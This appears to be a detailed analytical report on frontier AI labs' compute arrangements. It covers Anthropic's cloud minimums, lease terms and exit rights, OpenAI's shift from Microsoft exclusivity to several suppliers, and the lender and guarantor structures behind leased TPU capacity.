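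If Anthropic expects to fall short of the Amazon minimum, it saves nothing by moving work to another provider or by training fewer or smaller models, because the true-up rises by exactly the amount that its usage falls. Using more of Amazon's capacity also costs nothing extra until spending reaches the minimum. In September, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, as Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) recounts. A slowdown would reduce Anthropic's need for research compute but not the minimums it has agreed to pay.

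When a cloud contract expires, the provider keeps the chips and the lab loses the right to use them. Anthropic's contract with Google runs until July 2033 and its contract with Amazon until April 2036. No large cloud contract with a known end date runs later than that, so Anthropic's obligations that run to 2045 are probably mostly for data centres, such as the twenty-year leases with TeraWulf and Riot Platforms. Anthropic could therefore still have the right to use a building after losing the right to use the chips it first put there.

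### Anthropic's largest deals

The table shows the terms Tom's Hardware took from the October filing, with the higher Google minimum from the 2 November amendment. A material breach is a serious failure to do what the contract requires, and it is "uncured" if the company at fault doesn't fix it in the time allowed.

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term | Who may end the deal, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
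| Broadcom | Google TPUs, under equipment leases | About $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest | Five-year leases, with some capacity online in 2026 and more from 2027 | Neither side, except on default |
| Google | Google TPUs | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic, on Google's uncured material breach |
| TPU providers, including Google | Google TPUs | Estimated $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not disclosed; payment depends on the capacity made available and on deployment conditions |
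| Amazon | AWS capacity, including Trainium | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic, on Amazon's uncured material breach |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side, on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| Microsoft | Azure capacity with Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Anthropic, on Microsoft's uncured material breach, or for any undelivered tranche |
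| Nscale | Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Anthropic, on missed delivery or availability targets or an uncured material breach |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Either side, for $34.9 billion, if Lambda doesn't secure the facility lease in time; otherwise Anthropic, on missed delivery milestones or Lambda's uncured material breach |
| AMD | Instinct MI450 GPUs in Helios racks | Expected to exceed $20 billion, with no fixed dollar commitment | First capacity in 2027 | Anthropic, on AMD's uncured material breach |

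The last column covers only Anthropic's exits, except where it refers to either side or neither side. Suppliers normally also have rights if a customer stops paying.

Some of these amounts changed within weeks. The confidential draft that Reuters saw in September gave minimums of $111.1 billion for Google and $31.4 billion for Microsoft, and a maximum of $84.5 billion for SpaceXAI. Google's minimum was $114.5 billion in the October filing and $121.3 billion a week later. Anthropic and Google were amending their contract through October, so the increase was more than a change in accounting.

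Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips* refers to a $125.2 billion commitment for a five-year lease of TPU capacity. That amount is probably part of the $161.2 billion the table gives for all the Broadcom leases.

### Why the amounts don't add up to a total

The table mixes minimums, caps and an estimate, so adding all the amounts together gives neither the least Anthropic must pay nor the most it could pay. Anthropic must pay at least the minimums unless the provider breaks the contract. The SpaceXAI and Nscale amounts are caps, so Anthropic may pay less. The $125–150 billion for TPUs from 2028 is an estimate that depends on how much hardware suppliers make available and under what conditions.

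Anthropic's firm obligation under the SpaceXAI deal is far smaller than the $120.5 billion cap. According to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), the contracts would expire around the end of April and the end of June 2027 if either side gave notice as soon as the initial periods ended. Even at the full rate of about $3.1 billion a month through June, Anthropic would pay about $22 billion for the seven months from December. Payments for earlier months would add to that, but the total would still be far below the cap.

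News reports have added these numbers together anyway. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic expected to spend "at least" $518 billion with six partners, about 80% of it under commitments that it could not cancel or would have to pay regardless of use. The $518 billion matches the sum of the draft's amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, SpaceXAI and AMD. The first four total $413.7 billion, which is the 80% that Reuters described. Most of the remaining 20% was the SpaceXAI cap, so Anthropic could spend well under $518 billion without breaking any contract.

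Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion in cloud purchases. That is the sum of the October amounts for Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, including both caps. MarketWatch's estimate of up to $807 billion also combined commitments with potential spending on different terms, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* points out. Tom's Hardware added every deal in its table and got a range of $782 billion to $807 billion.

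The three cloud minimums and the Broadcom rent can reasonably be added together. The minimums come to $276.2 billion, and the rent brings the sum to $437.4 billion, nearly half of the $900.9 billion total. Anthropic has to pay at least $437.4 billion over the full terms unless a supplier breaches, a lease ends in default, or Microsoft fails to deliver some of its tranches.

The rest of that total is harder to trace. Sean notes that the obligations table in the 2 November amendment left out the estimated $125–150 billion for later TPUs. The other deals in the table above come to about $664 billion, even with the SpaceXAI and Nscale caps counted in full and AMD at $20 billion. Roughly $237 billion must therefore come mostly from other agreements, probably including long data-centre leases. That figure would be higher if Anthropic counted only the part of the SpaceXAI deal that neither side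 can cancel.

The same sum also buys different things under different contracts. Amazon's price covers the chips, the building, the electricity and the staff. Under its Anthropic Direct strategy, Anthropic leases chips from Broadcom under one agreement and pays for data-centre space under another, so a billion dollars of rent to Broadcom buys only the hardware. The dollar total is therefore a poor substitute for the number of chips or their power in estimating how much compute Anthropic controls.

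### How Anthropic can leave, and how SpaceX can

Anthropic has no ordinary way out of the Google and Amazon minimums before they expire. Cheaper capacity elsewhere, a fall in demand for Claude or a decision by Anthropic to slow its research would not count as a breach by the provider, and a brief outage probably wouldn't either. Microsoft's contract is slightly more flexible because Anthropic can cancel any tranche that Microsoft hasn't delivered, but it can't use this right to return chips that are already running.

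Anthropic's Broadcom leases may be even harder to escape. Reuters reports that certain payment or performance defaults could make much of the rent due at once. Such defaults could also limit Anthropic's use of a loan facility of up to $42 billion from Broadcom, which would otherwise help cover those payments.

The SpaceXAI contract works very differently, and either side can end it. SpaceX's prospectus from May included the sentence "The agreements may be terminated by either party upon 90 days' notice", which the software developer Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the same term from the filing. At that time, the payments were to run until May 2029.

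A week after SpaceX filed the prospectus, its chief executive, Elon Musk, described the deal somewhat differently. He wrote on X that the company had not committed to renting out Colossus for years, and called the deal "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter", Gizmodo reported. He added that SpaceX had asked for the short term. The Standard's *Musk says SpaceX agreed only six month Colossus AI lease to Anthropic* noted that the filing did not mention a six-month lease.

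Anthropic's S-1 later settled part of this disagreement. It confirmed the structure Musk had described, with initial periods that neither side can cancel, followed by the 90-day exit. The initial periods end in January and March 2027, more than 180 days after the first agreement in May 2026. Either the 180 days began later, for example when SpaceX delivered the capacity, or the companies changed the dates in one of their amendments through October.

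Musk also claimed on X that SpaceX keeps a right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's models do things that harm humanity, Fortune (2026) reported. The companies' press release did not include this condition, and Fortune could not establish whether the contract did. The passage about Anthropic that Willison quoted from SpaceX's prospectus mentions only the 90-day notice, and the reported terms in Anthropic's S-1 don't include the condition either. The contract could still contain the clause, but there is no good evidence for it beyond Musk's post.

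A special right to reclaim the chips would matter most before the initial periods end, because it could let SpaceX cut off Anthropic before the ordinary exit is available. Musk's wording leaves open who would decide what counts as harming humanity. SpaceX can give notice without a reason from January 2027 under one agreement and from March 2027 under the other. After those dates, the special right would matter only if it let SpaceX act in less than 90 days.

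Parameter reports that Musk said SpaceX might need the compute back if capacity became very tight, but would offer Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp". The reported contract terms contain no such transition beyond the notice period. Musk's intentions still matter because he would be able to control the election of SpaceX's board, according to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

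An unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts, circulated on X on 11 November, suggested that the deal would not last beyond mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. According to Infobae, neither company confirmed the summary, and there was no report that either had given notice. Anthropic's 10 November amendment left the terms unchanged.

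### What each side gets

For a lab, the main benefits of a long contract are access to scarce chips and a lower price. In the third quarter, Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, about half of its compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company told investors this compute cost significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Anthropic named short-term compute and $2.0 billion in charges for a donation-matching programme as the main reasons it went from an operating profit to a loss.

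The SpaceXAI deal could account for much of that expensive capacity. At the May agreement's rate of $1.25 billion a month, Anthropic would have paid SpaceXAI $3.75 billion over the quarter. Anthropic may have classed the deal as short-term, since its initial periods were short. If so, Anthropic was paying extra partly for speed and partly for the option to leave.

Minimum payments give a cloud company revenue it can rely on when it decides how much to build. They also shift much of the risk that AI demand will fall short from the cloud company to the lab. Sean calculates that the $110 billion minimum owed to Amazon makes up about 19% of the contracted future revenue that its cloud business reported at the end of September.

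The lab can't pass this risk on to its own customers as easily. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage, and that many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in contracted revenue still to come, a little over 1% of the compute and infrastructure obligations it reported in November. It has been offering business customers discounts for agreeing to fixed multi-year minimums, which would shift some of the risk to them.

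At the end of September, Anthropic had $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and undrawn credit, about twice the $70.7 billion in payments due over the following 12 months. The risk of a shortfall comes later in the decade, when yearly payments are higher and these funds would cover a smaller part of them. If revenue grew too slowly, Anthropic could not reduce its minimum cloud payments to match. If the suppliers agreed to transfer the contracts to another operator, that operator would presumably have to take over these payments too.

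SpaceX's contract gives it less certainty but more freedom. Its prospectus described the arrangement as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity in our infrastructure", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. If SpaceXAI needs more chips to train Grok, its own family of models, it can take them back after the notice period. But it might lose its largest AI customer just as quickly. One unnamed customer, which a source told Bloomberg was Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*.

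The equipment leases make the arrangement less flexible for both sides. Anthropic gets particular machines for five years, and Broadcom can't end the leases early to take a higher offer from another customer. But Anthropic bears most of the risk that newer chips will make those machines slow or expensive by comparison before the five years are over. It also has to coordinate separate suppliers. If the TPUs arrive before a data centre is ready, Anthropic might have to pay for chips it can't switch on, depending on when the rent starts.

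Late delivery is a risk under all of these contracts. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving behind schedule, according to Sean. There is no indication that this affects Anthropic, but a delay at one supplier can also delay the customers of the companies it supplies. Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda explicitly allow it to cancel undelivered capacity or leave after missed targets. The reported exit terms of the Google and Amazon contracts include no such right, so Anthropic could leave over a delay only if it amounted to a material breach that the provider failed to cure.

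Even a good right to cancel would only free Anthropic from paying for the missing chips. It would still need to find others at short notice, when suppliers may have already promised most of theirs to other customers. Its experience in the third quarter suggests that the replacements would cost much more.

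## How OpenAI moved from one exclusive cloud to several suppliers

OpenAI has not published a list of its compute contracts comparable to Anthropic's. It filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that it would not go public that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*. The best evidence about who decides where its models run comes from its joint announcements with Microsoft, press reports and what its suppliers tell their investors.

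### How Microsoft gave up its veto

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion, and became its exclusive cloud provider four years later, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). OpenAI could then use another company's machines only if Microsoft agreed. In June 2024, the two companies and Oracle announced that they would extend the AI platform of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, onto Oracle's cloud to give OpenAI more capacity, according to Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026). Under this arrangement, OpenAI would use Oracle's hardware through Microsoft's platform.

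In January 2025, on the day OpenAI announced Stargate, Microsoft said that a right of first refusal would replace its exclusivity on new capacity (Microsoft, 2025). Under such a right, OpenAI would normally have to offer each new capacity deal to Microsoft first and could go elsewhere only if Microsoft turned it down. The companies didn't publish the details, such as how long Microsoft had to decide or whether it had to match a competitor's price. Microsoft also said it had "approved" OpenAI's plan to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. GeekWire reported that this cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle on Stargate.

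Microsoft still required OpenAI to keep its API, which developers use to access its models from their own software, on Azure. OpenAI could train a model on Oracle's chips but couldn't sell developers access to it through Amazon's cloud.

In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) argues that this suited both companies, because OpenAI planned far more infrastructure than Microsoft would want to pay for. The API would stay exclusive to Azure until an independent panel confirmed that OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work as well as people. Microsoft's October announcement made an exception for American national security customers, whom OpenAI could serve from any cloud. OpenAI could also run its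 other products on any cloud.

The line between an API and other products soon became important. When OpenAI raised money from Amazon and others in February 2026, it and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Azure was still the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft skipped OpenAI’s 110B raise and says 'we’re still good'*, they added that OpenAI's own products would continue to run on Azure. This probably described their plans rather than a new restriction, since they also said that the October terms had not changed. An article reposted by index.vn said the next amendment removed the legal risk OpenAI faced from its Amazon deal.

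In that amendment, announced on 27 April 2026, Microsoft gave up its remaining exclusivity. OpenAI can serve all its products from any cloud, according to the terms published by both Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI. Microsoft remains the "primary" cloud partner, and new products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities".

Read literally, that exception applies only if Microsoft is both unable and unwilling to support a product, so Microsoft could hold up a launch elsewhere by declining to support a product it could run. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, takes it to mean "unable or unwilling", which would leave Microsoft no such veto. That seems the more natural reading for a deal meant to give OpenAI flexibility. The announcement also doesn't specify how long Azure's head start lasts.

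| Period | New computing capacity | API | Other products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2025 | Microsoft could block other clouds | Azure only | Azure, unless Microsoft agreed otherwise |
| January to October 2025 | Microsoft had first refusal, but had approved extra capacity mainly for research and training | Azure only | No general right to use other clouds announced |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | Microsoft could not block other suppliers | Azure only, except for American national security customers | Any cloud |
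| Since April 2026 | Microsoft cannot block other suppliers | Any cloud, after Azure | Any cloud, after Azure |

OpenAI made financial concessions to Microsoft in exchange for each of these freedoms. The January 2025 deal came with a large new Azure commitment of undisclosed size, and the October deal came with the $250 billion commitment. In April 2026, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue from reselling OpenAI's models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) presents this as what OpenAI gave up in exchange for ending the exclusivity. OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap.

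Microsoft also keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, though it is no longer exclusive. Under the October terms, Microsoft's rights included the model weights, the numbers a company needs to run a model. If OpenAI put all its compute into a pool, Microsoft could presumably still run the licensed models outside the pool, on its own chips.

### The contracts with other suppliers

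OpenAI's largest reported supplier contract is with Oracle, worth about $300 billion over five years. That is $60 billion a year on average, more than the $50 billion OpenAI expected to spend on all its compute in 2026. ServerNews' *Oracle насобирала деньги на расширение ИИ-инфраструктуры OpenAI* gives 2027 as the starting date. The two companies plan 4.5 gigawatts of American capacity beyond the first site at Abilene, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*.

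Amazon and CoreWeave have also signed large contracts with OpenAI. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* puts the original Amazon deal at $38 billion, and the companies have since enlarged it. Foley notes that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google Cloud before the April amendment.

In August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in southern Ohio with SB Energy, a SoftBank company. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Signs 20-Year 10-Gigawatt Ohio Data Center Lease Backed By Nvidia* that Nvidia is supporting the financing of the first 5 gigawatts and will be the exclusive chip supplier. In November, OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD chips from the neocloud TensorWave for six years. TensorWave will spread the chips across several data centres, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе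 AMD Instinct*.

| Supplier | Amount or size | Hardware and site | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion over five years | Several American sites; Nvidia Vera Rubin racks at Shackelford County, Texas | Signed; a New Mexico site may open late |
| Microsoft | $250 billion, on top of earlier commitments | Azure capacity | Signed |
| Amazon | $38 billion at first, later enlarged | AWS capacity | Signed and enlarged |
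| CoreWeave | About $22.4 billion | Nvidia GPUs | Signed |
| SB Energy | 8 or 10 gigawatts, for 20 years | Nvidia chips in southern Ohio | Signed lease; campus not yet built |
| TensorWave | 457 megawatts, for six years | AMD MI455X chips at several sites | Signed; first access planned for early to mid-2027 |

Reports differ on the size of the Ohio campus. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 10 gigawatts. *OpenAI to lease massive new AI data center in US* (Hürriyet Daily News) gives an eventual 8 gigawatts, along with at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation. The 8 gigawatts is probably the IT power and the 10 gigawatts the power for the whole site, as the ratio of 1.25 would fit the usual allowance for cooling and other overhead.

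Unlike these contracts, OpenAI's agreement with AMD is for chips rather than a finished service. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that advised OpenAI, describes it as a partnership to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs. Someone still has to buy, house and run the chips. The TensorWave contract covers this work for about 8% of the 6 gigawatts, if the two power figures are comparable.

Stargate's $500 billion doesn't belong in the table either, because much of Oracle's capacity for OpenAI is part of Stargate. Adding it to Oracle's $300 billion would count some of the same data centres twice.

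### Cuts, delays and conversions

OpenAI has already changed the Stargate plan by declining an expansion at Abilene. In June, Hsiao (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*, described the Ohio deal as completing OpenAI's shift from building its own compute to renting it. OpenAI expects to be a tenant for 20 years at the Ohio site, which could become the world's largest AI data centre.

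Oracle says the Abilene campus is nearly finished and that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra there. The next gigawatt-scale site, in Shackelford County, has all its permits, and Oracle expects Vera Rubin racks to be handed over there in the coming weeks. On 20 November, Oracle also said that it had raised all the money it needed to fulfil the OpenAI contract and that any reports to the contrary would be "incorrect and wrong" (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Even if Oracle has the money, it can't guarantee that every site will have electricity on time.

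Project Jupiter, a campus planned for OpenAI in New Mexico, shows why. A unit of the investment firm Blue Owl is developing it, with Oracle as the main tenant. In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to claim relief from its obligations because of events beyond its control. Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project* reports that Oracle could delay its rent by three years if the two sides agree that problems with power qualify. Oracle would still cover some costs in the meantime and owe rent for the full lease later.

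A person familiar with the deal told Reuters that the project was running a year late, according to Mint's *Analysis-Oracle, Blue Owl project delay sends ripples through AI financing, sources say*. Oracle disputes that the notice itself establishes a delay. The campus is designed for 2.45 gigawatts. If it counts towards the 4.5 gigawatts that Oracle and OpenAI plan beyond Abilene, it makes up more than half of that total. A dispute between Oracle and its landlord could therefore postpone a large part of OpenAI's capacity.

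In August 2026, TensorWave made a preliminary agreement to lease up to 650 megawatts at a Texas campus from the developer Fermi. Fermi ended the agreement after the two companies missed a deadline to complete it, and TensorWave announced the OpenAI contract shortly afterwards. TensorWave plans to deploy all the chips for OpenAI by early 2028, but will have to use other sites.

### Why the headline totals don't match

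In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI would develop more than $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure. *OpenAI's Microsoft contract negotiation is a necessary step toward a future IPO*, in Tom's Hardware, ties this to a goal of 30 gigawatts, which works out to about $47 billion per gigawatt. Axios, however, said OpenAI had "already committed" to spending the same $1.4 trillion.

The later figures are lower. In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that its compute bill would be about $600 billion, but a presentation in July put it at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). According to CNA, the $856 billion covers spending on compute and infrastructure by the end of 2030. If the February estimate covered the same period, OpenAI raised its plan by 43% in five months.

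These totals can't be reconciled with the $1.4 trillion because they probably measure different things. The $1.4 trillion seems to be the cost of building 30 gigawatts of infrastructure, no matter who pays for it or when. The $856 billion is what OpenAI itself expects to spend through 2030. If Oracle builds a data centre and rents it to OpenAI, the construction cost belongs in the first total and OpenAI's payments through 2030 belong in the second. Converting one into the other would require knowing the rent, the length of each contract and how much of the infrastructure OpenAI would pay for directly.

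The signed contracts don't match either total. The published amounts for Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave add up to about $610 billion, counting the Amazon deal at its original $38 billion. This sum is close to the February target only by coincidence, because it leaves out the Ohio lease, TensorWave and the enlargement of the Amazon deal, and includes some payments due after 2030. If the Oracle contract started in January 2027 and OpenAI paid in equal yearly amounts, $60 billion of the $300 billion would be due in 2031.

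It is also unclear how much of the $610 billion OpenAI would owe if it used less compute than planned. Some of these contracts may have minimum payments like Anthropic's, but the companies' announcements don't show whether they do.

The $856 billion is slightly more than the $840 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects from 2026 to 2030, according to CNA. If OpenAI spends $50 billion on compute this year and the plan covers the same five years, it would have to spend about $200 billion a year from 2027 to 2030. Several suppliers are building data centres on the assumption that OpenAI will be able to pay for them.

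### When one cloud rents from another

A cloud company is subcontracting when it fills an order with capacity rented from another company, as Microsoft does with neoclouds. The customer usually has a claim only against the company it signed with. If Microsoft used CoreWeave's chips to meet an Azure order from OpenAI, OpenAI could complain to Microsoft about a shortfall but would normally have no right to those particular chips.

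Microsoft is now reconsidering how much it rents this way. It is reviewing more than $80 billion in commitments to companies including CoreWeave, Nscale and Nebius because of high costs and delays, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Infobae's *Microsoft deja de utilizar servidores de Oracle* (2026). It has also been switching off servers rented from Oracle. It declined to renew the 2023 contract for them because their older Nvidia chips no longer met its needs. Microsoft had rented those servers for its Bing search engine, so losing them probably had little effect on OpenAI. But if Microsoft ended a contract that supplied OpenAI's Azure capacity, OpenAI would depend on Microsoft to replace it.

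Smaller changes can also delay capacity. The Indian Express' *Microsoft is winding down Oracle deal to rent AI cloud capacity* reports that IREN, another neocloud, delayed some capacity from the end of 2026 until January, and possibly late February, after Microsoft asked for changes to the network design. Whoever was going to use that capacity would have to wait, though they had no part in the decision.

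The owner of the chips can benefit from such a change. Oracle said in September that customers had renewed or taken over its expiring GPU capacity at prices 20% higher. Most of those chips were at least four years old, according to Exame. When a contract ends, the owner may therefore prefer a higher bidder to the original user.

Subcontracting also makes OpenAI's suppliers less independent of each other than they look. A serious problem at CoreWeave, for example, could reduce the computing capacity OpenAI gets from it directly. It could also reduce the capacity OpenAI gets through Azure, if Microsoft uses CoreWeave's chips for OpenAI.

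### Whether more suppliers give OpenAI more control

OpenAI has gained the freedom to choose its suppliers. In 2024, Microsoft could stop a $100 billion data centre project by being reluctant to fund it. OpenAI can now take such a project to Oracle, Amazon or SoftBank without asking Microsoft. This also improves its bargaining position, because a supplier that demands too much can lose the next contract to a competitor.

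The suppliers also depend on OpenAI. In January 2026, OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of contracted commercial revenue, or about $281 billion, according to The Decoder's *Nearly half of Microsoft's commercial contract backlog is tied to OpenAI*. Driving away a customer of that size would be very costly for Microsoft.

But two of OpenAI's suppliers, Oracle and Microsoft, account for $550 billion of the $610 billion in published contract amounts, or 90%, though the enlarged Amazon deal would lower that percentage. Microsoft still receives much of what OpenAI spends today. It had $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). That total includes both cloud services and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, reportedly 20%, and Microsoft didn't report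 them separately. OpenAI expected revenue of $36 billion for the year, so Microsoft's share would average $1.8 billion a quarter. Even if it was twice that in the third quarter, more than $6 billion would remain for cloud services, about half of OpenAI's average quarterly compute spending this year.

A new supplier helps little in an emergency unless it has spare chips. OpenAI can't quickly replace lost Azure capacity with a campus in Ohio that isn't built yet. Moving work between suppliers is also harder when they use different chips, since software tuned for Nvidia's GPUs may need substantial changes to run well on AMD's.

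Some of the new contracts also restrict OpenAI in ways that the old arrangement with Microsoft did not. Nvidia's exclusivity at the Ohio campus would prevent OpenAI from installing AMD's chips or the custom chip it is developing with Broadcom. OpenAI can choose another supplier for its next site, but the Ohio campus could provide a very large share of its future capacity.

Changing how OpenAI uses its existing capacity has probably also become harder. In 2024, moving its compute to another operator would have depended mainly on Microsoft, which could have dealt with its own subcontractors. Today it would involve at least seven direct suppliers: Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave, TensorWave and SB Energy. Any of them could refuse to transfer its contract if the contract requires its consent, and Oracle might first need approval from the landlords and lenders for its sites.

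## Lenders, guarantors and suppliers that are also shareholders

A lender that finances chips normally takes a lien on them, a legal claim that lets it seize and sell them if the borrower stops paying. Lenders can therefore influence what happens to a cluster without running anything on it. The TPUs that Anthropic leases are the best-documented case. Some of the companies involved also sell to Anthropic, lend to it or own part of it.

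### How the October deal works

On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic's S-1 became public, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley (2026) announced $63 billion of financing for chips that Anthropic will start to receive in 2027. A new special-purpose company borrows the money. The three banks arrange the first-lien loans, which the company must repay first if it runs short of money. Blackstone provides the committed part of the second-lien loans, which rank behind them. The first-lien loans are about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to two people cited in Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026).

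The company then buys TPUs and networking equipment from Broadcom and leases them to Anthropic, whose rent repays the loans. Broadcom also promises the company "residual value support": it will cover part of the loss if Anthropic defaults and the hardware sells for too little.

This structure exists because nobody involved wants to own the chips directly. The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*, which retells a Financial Times investigation, reports that Anthropic had no credit rating and couldn't borrow enough from banks. Google was already spending record sums, and Broadcom didn't want to tie up capital in chips it resells.

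Even with Broadcom's support, the loans were hard to arrange. Its chief executive, Hock Tan, spent almost two months persuading banks, and some considered pulling out as interest rates rose. He called them himself on the last weekend and promised higher interest and wider guarantees, according to a Wall Street Journal report retold in wallstreetONLINE's *Broadcom bürgt für Anthropic*.

### What Broadcom would pay after a default

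If Anthropic defaults on the lease and the racks sell for less than 72.5% of the outstanding lease amount, Broadcom pays the difference. If $40 billion were outstanding, for example, Broadcom would cover any shortfall below $29 billion.

| Sale price of the racks | Broadcom pays | The special-purpose company recovers | Loss left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | $32 billion | $8 billion |
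| $20 billion | $9 billion | $29 billion | $11 billion |
| $5 billion | $24 billion | $29 billion | $11 billion |

If the loans have shrunk in proportion to the lease, the first-lien lenders are owed 69% of $40 billion, or $27.6 billion. The guaranteed $29 billion would repay them in full, whatever the racks sell for. Blackstone and anyone else in the second lien would recover only $1.4 billion of their $12.4 billion.

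If the sale price is below the guaranteed level, Broadcom pays only the difference. The lenders still lose the other $11 billion in this example, but a lower price adds only to Broadcom's loss. The price could fall a long way. According to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA argues that TPUs are harder to lease to a new user than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. A default would also probably come when demand for AI chips in general was weak.

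Instead of paying, Broadcom could take over the lease, arrange a sale, or, under certain conditions, resell the racks to the seller at a fixed price, according to International Business Times' *Broadcom Stock Tumbles 7% as Redburn Downgrade Flags $43 Billion AI Backstop*, which cites the company's filing of 27 October. If it took over the lease, the chip maker would become the tenant and could gain the right to use a large part of Anthropic's computing power without buying the lab or the chips.

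Broadcom puts its maximum liability at about $43 billion. The exposure grows as racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. A chart in Broadcom's investor presentation shows the exposure falling in a straight line to zero over five years of payments, according to TradingCenter.it's *Azioni Broadcom, 63 miliardi per Anthropic*. Broadcom, which has an interest in selling the chips, considers it unlikely that it will have to pay, partly because it expects Anthropic to become strongly profitable.

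### The June deal and Google's guarantees

The October deal follows the pattern of a $35 billion transaction in June, led by the investment firm Apollo with Blackstone. The June deal paid for the TPUs that AI XPV Platform leases to Anthropic for the Fluidstack sites. Broadcom (2026) described it as the first step in a plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts through 2028 for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. A note in Broadcom's quarterly report puts the company's maximum exposure on the June deal at $29 billion and describes the same right to take over the lease.

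Before the June deal closed, investors expected three layers of debt, of about $6 billion, $25 billion and $4.5 billion, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Broadcom supported most of this debt, so the lenders were relying mainly on Broadcom's credit. The deal received an investment-grade rating, which marks debt that agencies consider relatively safe. The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026) notes that the three main agencies had not yet published a rating for Anthropic itself.

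If the two guarantees are separate, which Broadcom has not confirmed, their combined maximum is $72 billion. Broadcom held about $24 billion in cash in August and generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to 2 August, so the maximum equals about five quarters of free cash flow at that rate. Broadcom could probably survive paying it, but it would also lose one of its largest customers in the same default.

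More deals like these may follow. The two financings total $98 billion, while Anthropic's Broadcom leases come to $161.2 billion excluding interest. If that rent roughly matches the price of the hardware, more than $60 billion of chips still need a buyer. Moody's, the ratings agency, has warned that the risk to Broadcom would increase if it did several such deals in a short time.

Google guarantees data centres rather than chips. It has backed ten projects with a combined capacity of 2.4 gigawatts, according to The Decoder, starting with TeraWulf's campus in New York State. Google promised to cover the rent there if the tenant defaulted, which helped support a $3.2 billion construction bond, and it received a stake in TeraWulf in exchange. Google could owe up to $44 billion if every tenant across the ten projects defaulted, but it records only $815 million of this as a liability.

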